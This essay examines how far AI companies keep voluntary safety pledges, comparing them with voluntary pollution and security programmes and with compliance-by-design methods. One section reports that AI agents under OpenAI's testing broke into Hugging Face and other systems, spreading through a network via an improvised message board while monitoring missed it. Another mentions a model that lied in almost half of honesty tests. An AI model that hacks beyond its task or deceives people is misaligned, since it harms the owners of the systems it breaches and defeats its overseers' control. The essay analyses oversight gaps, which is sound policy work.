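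xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but also describes it as just below the threshold, which makes sense only if 49% is the share of lies. On that reading the model passed. It also shows how lenient the limit was, because a model could lie in almost half of the test's cases and still meet xAI's standard.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

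Anthropic changed its promise openly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February and no longer committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish.

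Second, governments had done less than Anthropic hoped. The company had expected to use evidence of dangerous capabilities to persuade others to act, but the evidence was too uncertain to make a strong case, and American politics had shifted towards competition and growth.

Third, Anthropic might be unable to meet the higher safeguards alone. It pointed to a security standard designed to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND, the research organisation behind the standard, describes it as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined its higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

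Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, explains the company's worry that less responsible developers could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down alone. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with the added claim that it would be bad for everyone if the careful company lost the race.

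Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the change, argued that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher), because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force a ruinous slowdown. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. But if a strict promise discourages a company from finding danger, a weaker one could lead it to report more honestly.

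Critics answer that competition was the original reason to make a binding promise. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi argues that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments and notes that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made them. One commenter on Karnofsky's post about the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled employees describing the old policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold Anthropic to. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommends that the company reverse the change.

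Anthropic replaced the old promise with a policy that separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments", and promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review those reports in certain circumstances, but Anthropic wrote in February that its current models did not yet require this.

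Karnofsky's argument is reasonable, but it depends on what those reports contain. If Anthropic plainly states that a model is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate, the public will learn something the old policy discouraged the company from disclosing. But the company can now admit this and carry on, which the old promise was meant to prevent. Anthropic's account of 2025 also weakens its case, because if a firm requirement forced it to build better filters that year, softer goals may not have the same effect when the work becomes harder.

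No published evidence shows that Anthropic was about to break the old promise when the company withdrew it. Anthropic says it acted before its models reached the higher levels. It also explained the change publicly, as it had agreed in Seoul to do. By 8 July, the policy had reached version 3.4.

The change probably had few legal consequences, because Anthropic had addressed California's SB 53 in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, published shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher calls the framework significantly thinner than the scaling policy and objects that it defines risk levels without attaching binding safeguards to them. On Gallagher's account, the law holds Anthropic only to vague promises, because the detailed ones are in a voluntary policy. This arrangement makes it safer for a company to publish ambitious goals, but it leaves California unable to enforce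 the promises that matter most.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's disputed February clause concerned what a model might do inside the company, before any customer used it. This danger became real in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether agents can turn software flaws into working attacks. The agents also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account at another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

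OpenAI had received a warning on 27 June, weeks before the breach. A security tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

OpenAI may also have been warned of the danger before the breach. Duball describes a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months earlier. The emails reportedly show executives asking for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

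Critics focused on the promise to halt development at the Critical level. Calvin told Fortune (2026) in July that the model appeared to have met the Critical criteria, and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, agreed that this was the plain reading. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that OpenAI had not confirmed whether the model met the threshold. The company said only that none of the models involved was planned for upcoming release. In September it called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical, which implies that it had not given that rating to the models behind the break-in.

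The public evidence does not settle who is right. One series of break-ins does not prove that a model can exploit unknown flaws in "many" hardened critical systems. It might show that the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal, which would meet the framework's other test. The answer depends on how well defended the targets were and how new the attack was, and OpenAI itself judges both.

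The incident also exposed a gap between OpenAI's protections for customers and those inside the company. OpenAI believes, based on later testing, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. Its monitoring of agents had concentrated on internal coding and major training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, describes another internal model that failed in ways its evaluations had missed. The company then paused access to that model. The stricter reading of the February clause would have required stronger internal protection months earlier, though nobody can show that this would have stopped the agents in this incident.

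OpenAI has since isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, the default was to let the test continue unless staff had a reason to stop it.

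Broader pledges followed, including the clause on unintended hacking in the September accord with the White House. OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The rewrite could close the gaps in the old text or loosen its promise to halt. Plaintiffs in a California class action argue that the breach violated the state's computer fraud law and that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

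Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause. That August, unlike OpenAI, it said its most capable models would not need a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but its old policy would at least have given outsiders a published promise against which to judge that conclusion.

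### Reinterpreting, ignoring and rewriting

The disputed cases differ in what the company did with its promise, and each response calls for a different remedy.

| Case | Response | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Reinterpreted the promise | Fairly strong, but the text gives OpenAI some support |
| Google, Deep Think | Reinterpreted it, by treating the update as an old model | Weak, because Google says it ran new evaluations |
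| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 | Ignored it, or added an exemption afterwards | Strong if the Midas Project's figures are right |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Rewrote it | No known breach before the change |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Did not apply the Critical rating | Unresolved |

An independent body that ruled on unclear wording before a launch would help prevent companies from reinterpreting their commitments. It would do little to stop a company from ignoring a clear limit. In that case, outsiders mainly need test results and a regulator willing to act. Neither remedy prevents a company from rewriting its promise. That would take a law setting minimum safeguards, or an agreement by the company that any weaker version will take effect only after a long notice period.

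These responses are not always easy to tell apart. xAI would probably call its decision an interpretation, since it argued that the limit did not cover coding models. OpenAI first reinterpreted its framework in February and promised to rewrite the disputed clause later.

### Why the cases cannot show how often companies break promises

These cases are known because somebody had a reason to publicise them. The Midas Project looks for broken promises, and Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in describing the times they acted carefully. None of the three is likely to write about an ordinary launch in which a company ran the required tests and found no problems.

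Nobody has published a count of the launch decisions to which a promise applied, so the number of known breaches does not show how often companies break their promises. If campaigners found four real breaches in a year, the rate would be 10% for 40 such decisions and 1% for 400.

Some failures would never appear as cases. If the pressure Karnofsky describes led a company to test a model leniently and conclude that it was below a threshold, no safeguard would be required and outsiders would see an uneventful launch. To estimate how often companies keep their promises, researchers would have to examine every major release over a fixed period, list the promises that applied to each, and inspect internal tests as well as public documents.

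## Voluntary programmes in other industries

Nobody can yet say how often AI companies keep their safety promises, but economists have studied voluntary programmes in manufacturing for decades. Since 1987, many US factories have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year, whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme. Researchers therefore have figures from before and after a company joined a programme, and from similar companies that never joined, whereas researchers studying AI companies have neither.

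### The problem of self-selection

As with AI pledges, careful companies may be more willing to join a voluntary programme, which would make it look better than it is. Economists call this problem self-selection. It can also make a programme look worse than it is if heavy polluters join to improve their image.

Researchers usually start by comparing members with non-members of similar size that make similar products. This doesn't account for differences they cannot measure well, such as how much a chief executive cares about pollution. They can also compare each company before and after it joined, which removes the influence of any trait that stays the same. But this relies on companies that joined or left during the study, and there may be few of them.

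A cleverer method is to find something that pushes a company to join but has no other effect on the outcome. Economists call this an instrument. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Suppose officials in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there. Dow now has to pay for the clean-up anyway, so joining a pollution programme costs it less. Its membership also covers a plant in Louisiana, where the New Jersey officials have no influence. By studying many plants like the Louisiana one, researchers can estimate the effect of membership when a plant's own circumstances did not cause the company to join.

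The estimate would be wrong if Dow developed a cheaper filter in New Jersey and then installed it in Louisiana. The New Jersey officials would then have reduced Louisiana's pollution without any help from the programme.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

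Members set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The code on pollution required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox wrote in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

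King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because the reported chemicals ranged from chlorine gas to food colouring. They then calculated the expected pollution for a plant of a given size in a given part of the industry, and tracked how each firm's plants compared with that figure.

Members polluted more than comparable firms and improved more slowly. The gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, partly because they could then estimate the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left. Neither method showed any benefit from membership.

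The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but most of the acceleration happened outside Responsible Care. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about two. A simple before-and-after comparison would have missed this difference and made the programme look highly successful. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly, by turning critics' attention to the companies that had not joined. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate its benefits.

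Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used instrumental variables and reached a harsher conclusion. They studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent non-member's. Pollution across all the plants fell by 4% a year, so the estimated increase was equivalent to undoing more than three years of that decline.

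The figure may be too high. One of the study's instruments was whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, and long-standing members could differ from other firms in ways that also affect pollution. An earlier version of the study, with fewer plants, found no clear average effect on pollution per employee. But neither version found that membership reduced pollution.

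Membership may have protected companies from scrutiny. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that members received fewer planned inspections from the federal workplace safety agency than non-members. That agency does not police emissions, but if environmental officials and campaigners also scrutinised members less, members would have had less reason to pay for cleaner equipment.

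The results for accidents are more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. They counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital.

That estimate depends heavily on how many accidents members would have had without the programme. Members actually had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12. The slides *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* estimate that the members' rate would have been 4.31 without the programme, nearly four times the non-members' rate. Members do own larger and more polluting plants, but a gap that wide is hard to believe, and the result passed only a weak test of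 statistical significance.

When the same researchers instead matched members with similar non-members, they estimated that membership prevented 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, which would be a fall of roughly 30%. This estimate seems more plausible, although matching cannot correct for unmeasured differences between the two groups.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast with pollution by what companies gain. An accident can lead to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can reduce the risk fairly cheaply by paying more attention to safety. Responsible Care encouraged this by requiring chief executives to sign annual safety reports and face their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution, however, often requires expensive new equipment and may bring the company no profit. Companies seem to have kept the promise that cost them little and benefited them, as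 the incentive model for AI companies would predict.

### The 33/50 programme

Unlike Responsible Care, the EPA's 33/50 programme had a numerical target. The agency launched it in 1991 to cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined. They did not have to set their own targets and could leave without penalty. The EPA offered them publicity, certificates and a chance to share information. It announced that the country had reached the 50% target a year early, in 1994.

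Much of that reduction was not due to the programme. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994) found that companies outside the programme had made 26% of the reductions, and that 40% had taken place before the programme began. The EPA measured progress from 1988, three years before it invited companies to join.

Economists disagree about whether the EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program reduced chemical releases. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies from 1991 to 1993 and found, after correcting for self-selection, that joining led to a statistically significant fall in releases. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, studied 19 groups of industries up to 1995 and attributed the fall to a trend independent of the programme.

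Innes and Sam (2008) discuss why the two studies differ. The estimated effect disappears once researchers allow for changes that affected every company in a given year. Releases were already falling across industry, so researchers who do not separate out that decline can mistake it for the effect of joining.

The choice of comparison group matters too, as figures from Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, show:

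| Firms compared, 1991 to 1995 | Participants' reduction | Non-participants' reduction |
|---|---|---|
| All firms in the EPA's data | 41.8% | 30.4% |
| Publicly traded firms in the main sample | 42.4% | 43.6% |

Joining appears to make a difference of 11 percentage points in the full data and none among publicly traded firms. Within participating firms, Vidovic and Khanna then compared plants that had made their own commitment with plants that had not, and again found no effect. But Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, concluded that the programme did reduce releases. Economists have not settled whether the programme worked, even though it had a numerical target, compulsory data reporting and more than a thousand members, so a quick answer about AI pledges is unlikely.

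Any effect of voluntary programmes was probably modest. Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer examined seven such programmes, including 33/50, and in the magazine Resources they describe effects of around 5%. They consider that worth having, but not enough for a government that wants dramatic changes in behaviour.

### Outside certification

Self-assessment was a weakness of Responsible Care, and outside certification is the usual remedy. The best-known example is ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. Auditors certify that a company has a system for setting, checking and meeting environmental goals, but the standard does not limit how much the company may pollute.

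Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found in 2005 that certified facilities cut their pollution more than uncertified ones, and Michael Toffel reached the same conclusion in 2006 with a different method. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, call these the two most systematic comparisons. They also cite a 2005 study by King and colleagues that found a weak negative effect. Some earlier surveys favoured certification, but their respondents were probably the managers who had chosen to seek it.

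Potoski, Prakash and Toffel's results suggest that audits can make companies follow a standard even if the auditors' findings stay private. That would be encouraging for AI, where companies are likely to keep many audit findings confidential.

From 2005 the trade association behind Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory and modelled it on ISO 14001. This allowed a cleaner test, because researchers could compare the change at members' plants with the change at other chemical plants. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no detectable effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

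Certification may have come too late to change much. By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75% of Responsible Care's original activities, up from 13% in 1988. The auditors also checked management systems, not levels of pollution. The auditors that AI companies agreed to hire in September 2026 could have the same problem if they check procedures rather than models.

### Sanctions and the threat of law

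The EPA's Strategic Goals Program for metal finishers, which ran from 1998 to 2002, seemed to have the features that 33/50 lacked. Each participating facility committed to numerical targets, including a 90% cut in releases of organic toxic chemicals, and reported its progress every year. The EPA had also proposed strict new rules on the industry's wastewater, so companies had reason to fear that they would face binding rules without a voluntary programme.

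Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2007), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs*, found no robust evidence that facilities reduced their air emissions by joining the EPA's voluntary programme for metal finishers. Facilities that faced a greater threat of regulation cut their emissions more, whether or not they had joined. If the threat caused those cuts, the programme added little to its effect. In 2003 the EPA exempted metal finishers from the final rules, and their trade association called the exemption "the achievement of a generation".

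The metal finishers' goals were specific and demanding, but that does not seem to have been enough. This complicates a common explanation for why voluntary programmes disappoint, which is that their goals are weak. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled nine studies and linked poor performance to weak goals, according to EPOnline's *Study* (2008).

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied the effects of routine inspection and threatened punishment separately. They looked at which American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act followed through on a commitment to police themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying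 the law. Threats may have this effect because a company that signs to escape punishment has achieved its aim by signing.

The most encouraging case is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American operators set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. King and Lenox report that Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its assessment of an operator, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King likewise concludes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes depend on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use outside checks.

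But the evidence from nuclear power is a case study without a comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in industries with few companies, nearly all of them tend to join a programme at the same time, which makes its effect hard to identify. Programmes with sanctions have the strongest theoretical case and one impressive example, but less statistical evidence than weaker programmes.

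### The Secure by Design pledge

Responsible Care and ISO 14001 mainly govern how a company manages itself. The Secure by Design pledge is closer to compliance-by-design because it asks software makers to change their products. According to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which launched the pledge in 2024, 68 companies signed at launch and promised to work for a year towards "measurable progress" on seven goals.

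The Record's *These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge* lists the goals:

- expand multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password
- eliminate default passwords
- eliminate entire categories of vulnerability
- get more customers to install security patches
- publish a policy for people who want to report vulnerabilities
- include more data in vulnerability reports
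- give customers more information about intrusions

Eliminating default passwords is a good example of building a rule into a product. When every copy ships with the same password, the maker has to rely on customers to change it. Removing the shared password stops attackers from using it, even against customers who would never have changed it. The goals on disclosure and intrusions are useful, but they mostly help people find and respond to existing problems.

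The pledge attracted signatories quickly. CISA later counted more than 250, and Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* put the number at 367 in mid-2026. Progress is harder to judge. After six months, companies told The Record that they had made significant improvements, and Jack Cable, then a CISA official, told the publication that the pledge was helping companies make incremental improvements faster than before.

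ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA's cyber resilience program* notes that the programme's goals are not legally binding and that CISA has little recourse if a company pursues only the ones it likes. Cable said officials would not remove companies from the list for falling behind. CISA links to companies' own progress reports but does not endorse the companies or their products.

Self-selection is a problem here too. CISA cites Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative as a sign that large companies have embraced secure design, but Microsoft announced that initiative in November 2023, before the pledge existed. Bright Defense, a security firm, suggests that buyers ask a signatory what it changed after joining, and ask other suppliers what they have done towards the same goals. Researchers could make this comparison systematically, without relying on companies' own reports, by buying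 products from signatories and non-signatories, including versions from before 2024, and checking them for default passwords.

### Applying these findings to AI

AI has far fewer companies than the chemical industry. King and Lenox had data on thousands of plants, and their models still explained only a small part of the variation in improvement. If nearly every leading AI developer signs a pledge at once, researchers will also have no similar companies to compare them with.

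In that respect AI is more like nuclear power, where self-regulation appears to have worked. But Rees attributes the institute's success partly to regulation that limited competition between operators and partly to a regulator that could punish them. AI companies compete fiercely, and no American regulator has comparable power to shut down a dangerous model.

The worst harms from AI are also too rare for counting them to show whether a voluntary programme works. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found 304 serious accidents in 23,780 plant-years, or about 1.3 per 100 plants a year. Ten AI companies with the same rate would have about one accident every eight years, or about one every 11 years if a programme cut the risk by 30%. The companies and their models would have changed completely before anyone could detect that difference.

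Near misses and failed safety tests are more common, so reports of them could serve the same purpose as toxic-release reports in the chemical industry. For this to work, every developer would have to report them in the same way, including those that had not signed a voluntary framework. Careful companies might still look worse because they find and report more problems. King and Lenox raised the same concern about Responsible Care, whose members may have appeared to pollute more because they reported their emissions more accurately.

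The contrast between accidents and pollution may be the most useful finding for AI. A developer suffers directly if someone steals its model's weights or its agent deletes a customer's files, much as a chemical company suffers from an explosion at its own plant. If a stranger uses a model to help make a weapon, most of the harm falls on other people, as with pollution. Voluntary promises should therefore protect developers and their customers more than they protect everyone else.

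## What compliance-by-design means and what its critics say

A company has little commercial reason to keep a promise that mainly protects strangers, and even less if the safeguard needs constant attention. A rule built into a product keeps applying even if managers lose interest, unless somebody removes it. AI developers took this idea from two older fields, business software and privacy law.

### Origins in business software

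In 2007 three computer scientists, Shazia Sadiq, Guido Governatori and Kioumars Namiri, proposed that companies build legal requirements into their business processes at the design stage. Recent corporate scandals had made such requirements more important. The researchers demonstrated the approach on purchasing, where a typical rule is that the person who approves an order cannot also pay the invoice.

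Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, adds corrective measures, which limit the damage after a breach, to the preventive and detective ones. *Capturing Compliance Requirements* gives everyday examples of process controls, such as approvals and separation of duties, and lists management reviews among the detective controls.

Governatori favours prevention partly because detection is hard to maintain. Laws and services keep changing, and a company that writes a separate automated check for every requirement soon has more checks than its staff can keep up to date.

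### The method step by step

An analyst starts with the text of a rule and rewrites each clause as a formal statement, with conditions and an effect. The analyst also has to decide what type of obligation it is, because the type determines what counts as a breach. Governatori takes several examples from the Australian telecoms industry's consumer code:

- A punctual obligation applies at one moment. A phone company must acknowledge a complaint immediately if the customer makes it by phone.
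- An achievement obligation has a deadline. If the complaint comes by email, the company has two working days to acknowledge it.
- A maintenance obligation applies throughout a period. While the company investigates a disputed bill, it must not pursue the customer for the disputed amount.

Some rules also specify what happens after a breach. A restaurant that fails to display its alcohol licence might have to pay a fine. Under Governatori's method, paying the fine can compensate for the breach, so a process that contains a breach can still count as compliant. Other duties still apply after a breach. A phone company that misses the two-day deadline still has to acknowledge the complaint.

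Next, the analyst draws the process as a chart of tasks and decisions, and attaches to each task the facts that it makes true. A program then works out every possible route through the chart, called a trace. If a company does task A and then either C alone or B followed by D and E in any order, there are three traces: A-C, A-B-D-E and A-B-E-D. At each step n of a trace t, the program keeps two lists:

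State(t, n) = the facts that hold after step n

Force(t, n) = the obligations that apply at step n

The process breaches a maintenance obligation if, at any step, the obligation is in Force but the required fact is missing from State. It breaches an achievement obligation if the deadline passes before the required fact appears. A process fully complies only if every one of its traces complies.

Suppose a phone company's billing software automatically demands payment of any bill that is 14 days late. One trace might look like this:

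| Step | Event | Obligations in force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A customer disputes a bill by email | Acknowledge within two working days; do not pursue the disputed amount | Nothing breached yet |
| 2 | Staff acknowledge the complaint the next day | Do not pursue the disputed amount | Acknowledgement duty met |
| 3 | The billing software demands payment | Do not pursue the disputed amount | Breach |
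| 4 | Staff resolve the complaint | None | The breach has already happened |

The complaints team and the billing team may each have followed their procedures. An auditor who sampled a few complaints could easily miss the problem, because it arises only when an investigation takes longer than the billing software allows. The program finds the problem because it tries every route, including the slow ones. The company can then make the billing software wait for the complaints team, before any customer receives an improper demand.

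The same formal rules can also govern the process once it is running. Many companies use a workflow engine, software that assigns tasks and controls their order. Governatori argues that if the engine runs every task exactly as the chart specifies, every case will comply and the company may not need to monitor or audit them. If employees can choose what to do and when, the chart is only a blueprint, and the company needs other ways to check what they did. A company that has no chart but keeps good logs can have the program replay each case afterwards and look for breaches.

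Hashmi, Governatori and colleagues write in *Are We Done with Business Process Compliance* that researchers have paid much more attention to the design stage than to what happens later. This matters for AI because a model's behaviour is much harder to predict from a chart than a business process is.

### The Regorous evaluation

Governatori's team built the method into a program called Regorous and tested it in May and June 2012, a few months before a new version of the telecoms code took effect. They translated the section on complaints by hand, turning roughly 100 clauses and the definitions they relied on into 176 formal rules, 33 of which only defined terms. The rules contained 90 distinct achievement obligations and 11 maintenance obligations, so the section mostly listed things to do by a deadline.

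The company that took part had never formally described its processes. Its own experts helped the researchers draw them, and Regorous then found several places where the processes would break the new code. The company already knew about some of these, and its analysts agreed that the others were real problems too. The team then corrected the existing processes and designed the new ones that the code required, which gave six process models in all. Regorous checked five of them within seconds. The largest, with 41 tasks and 12 decision points, took about 40 seconds on a laptop.

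This is good evidence that the method can handle a real industry code and find problems that experienced staff missed. It is weaker evidence that the method works better than the alternatives, because Governatori does not report how many problems Regorous missed or how a careful lawyer would have done with the same charts. He also helped invent the method and tested it at a single company. Regorous checked the company's plans, so its results do not show whether staff handled complaints lawfully once the code was in force.

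### Privacy by design and Article 25

Privacy regulators developed a looser version of the idea. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, promoted "privacy by design" from the 1990s. The European Union later made a version of it compulsory through Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main data protection law, which has applied since 25 May 2018.

Article 25 of the GDPR requires organisations to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to put data protection principles into effect, when they plan how to process personal data and while they process it. By default, they may process only the data they need for each purpose. A social network, for example, should not make a new user's profile visible to everyone unless the user chooses that.

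Unlike Governatori's method, Article 25 does not involve translating the law into logic. It also allows organisations to consider cost, available technology and risk. Bygrave (2017), in *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, calls it a "qualified duty" and predicts that its flaws will probably limit its influence on how developers build information systems. One limitation is that the duty falls on the organisation that decides how to use personal data, which often did not write the software.

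Lawyers and engineers both struggle to specify what the duty of privacy by design requires. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (Pohle, 2019) reports that the legal scholar Ira Rubinstein criticised the GDPR for leaving unclear what steps organisations should take to comply, and argues that engineers deserve similar criticism. Two teams could therefore both say they practise privacy by design while building quite different systems.

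### When a safeguard enters an AI system

In AI, it matters when developers add a safeguard, because the earlier they add it, the more of the system they can design around it.

| Stage | Example | Type of control | By design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Leave dangerous material out of the training data | Preventive | Yes |
| Training | Train the model to refuse harmful requests | Preventive | Yes |
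| Surrounding system, built in | Let an agent make payments only through a program that checks for approval | Preventive | Yes |
| Surrounding system, added later | Put a filter on a finished chatbot | Preventive | No |
| Monitoring in use | Review logs of what an agent has done | Detective | No |
| Repair after an incident | Patch the flaw and contact the people affected | Corrective | No |

Some safeguards in the surrounding system therefore count as "by design" and others do not. A practical way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if somebody removed the safeguard. The agent in the table could not make a payment without the approval program, because the program is its only route to the bank account. The chatbot would still work without the filter, but it would also give the harmful answers that the filter blocks.

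Monitoring can sometimes prevent harm. OpenAI's monitor for ChatGPT Agent, for example, was preventive because it checked answers before showing them.

A safeguard added early can be weaker than one added later. For example, a filter on a company's own servers may be harder to bypass than the refusals trained into an open-weight model. The scale shows where a developer put a safeguard, but only testing can show how well it works.

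### Utah's prescribing pilot

A pilot in Utah shows how one product can move from preventive to detective control. In October 2026, the state let an AI system from Nolla Health, a digital health company, start issuing initial prescriptions for acne, with doctors reviewing them in three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the system produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes.

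For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). This review is a preventive control built into the process, because no prescription can reach a patient without it. It does not change the AI model, which may still recommend the wrong cream.

In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. The review is now a detective control, meaning it can find mistakes only after the prescription is issued, so a patient might use the wrong treatment for several days before a doctor sees the case.

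In the third stage, a doctor checks 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system escalates. If the system made ten dangerous mistakes in a month and none had yet caused a noticeable side effect, a random 10% sample would have about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of missing all ten.

Nolla can move to the next stage only if it meets safety targets and the state approves in writing. The targets include 95% agreement with doctors and no serious adverse events. These are sensible conditions, but 100 patients are too few to rule out uncommon harms. Even if each patient had a 3% chance of a serious adverse event, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none among the first 100.

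The company's chief medical adviser told KSL that the system handles only treatments that patients apply to the skin, and that the company's clinicians take over cases that need other medicines (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). This restriction seems to stay in place throughout. If the software enforces it, the restriction is a better example of compliance-by-design than the doctors' reviews, because it does not depend on anyone noticing a mistake.

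The safeguards are also more than a voluntary promise. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain rules for Nolla for 12 months, provided it follows the safety plan it proposed. The agreement also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to avoid liability for physical harm that the AI's output causes.

### The evidence for building rules in

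Supporters of compliance-by-design claim that it leaves fewer gaps, makes problems cheaper to fix and gives auditors better proof.

The claim about gaps has the most support. Regorous checked every route through a process and found breaches that staff did not know about. But this requires a complete chart of the process, and nobody can list every conversation a chatbot might have, so the result applies better to an agent that follows a fixed procedure than to a general-purpose assistant.

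Early repairs are plausibly cheaper, since changing a chart costs less than compensating thousands of customers. In Governatori's evaluation, the company corrected its processes before the code took effect, which fits this argument, but he did not measure any savings. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, predict that automation will reduce the cost of compliance. They cite an estimate that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system. That figure gives a company a reason to look for savings, but it is not evidence that automation would provide them.

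Regorous's design makes the claim about auditors partly true. When it finds a breach, it reports the trace, task and rule involved, which gives an auditor something specific to check. Governatori did not test whether auditors then reach better conclusions.

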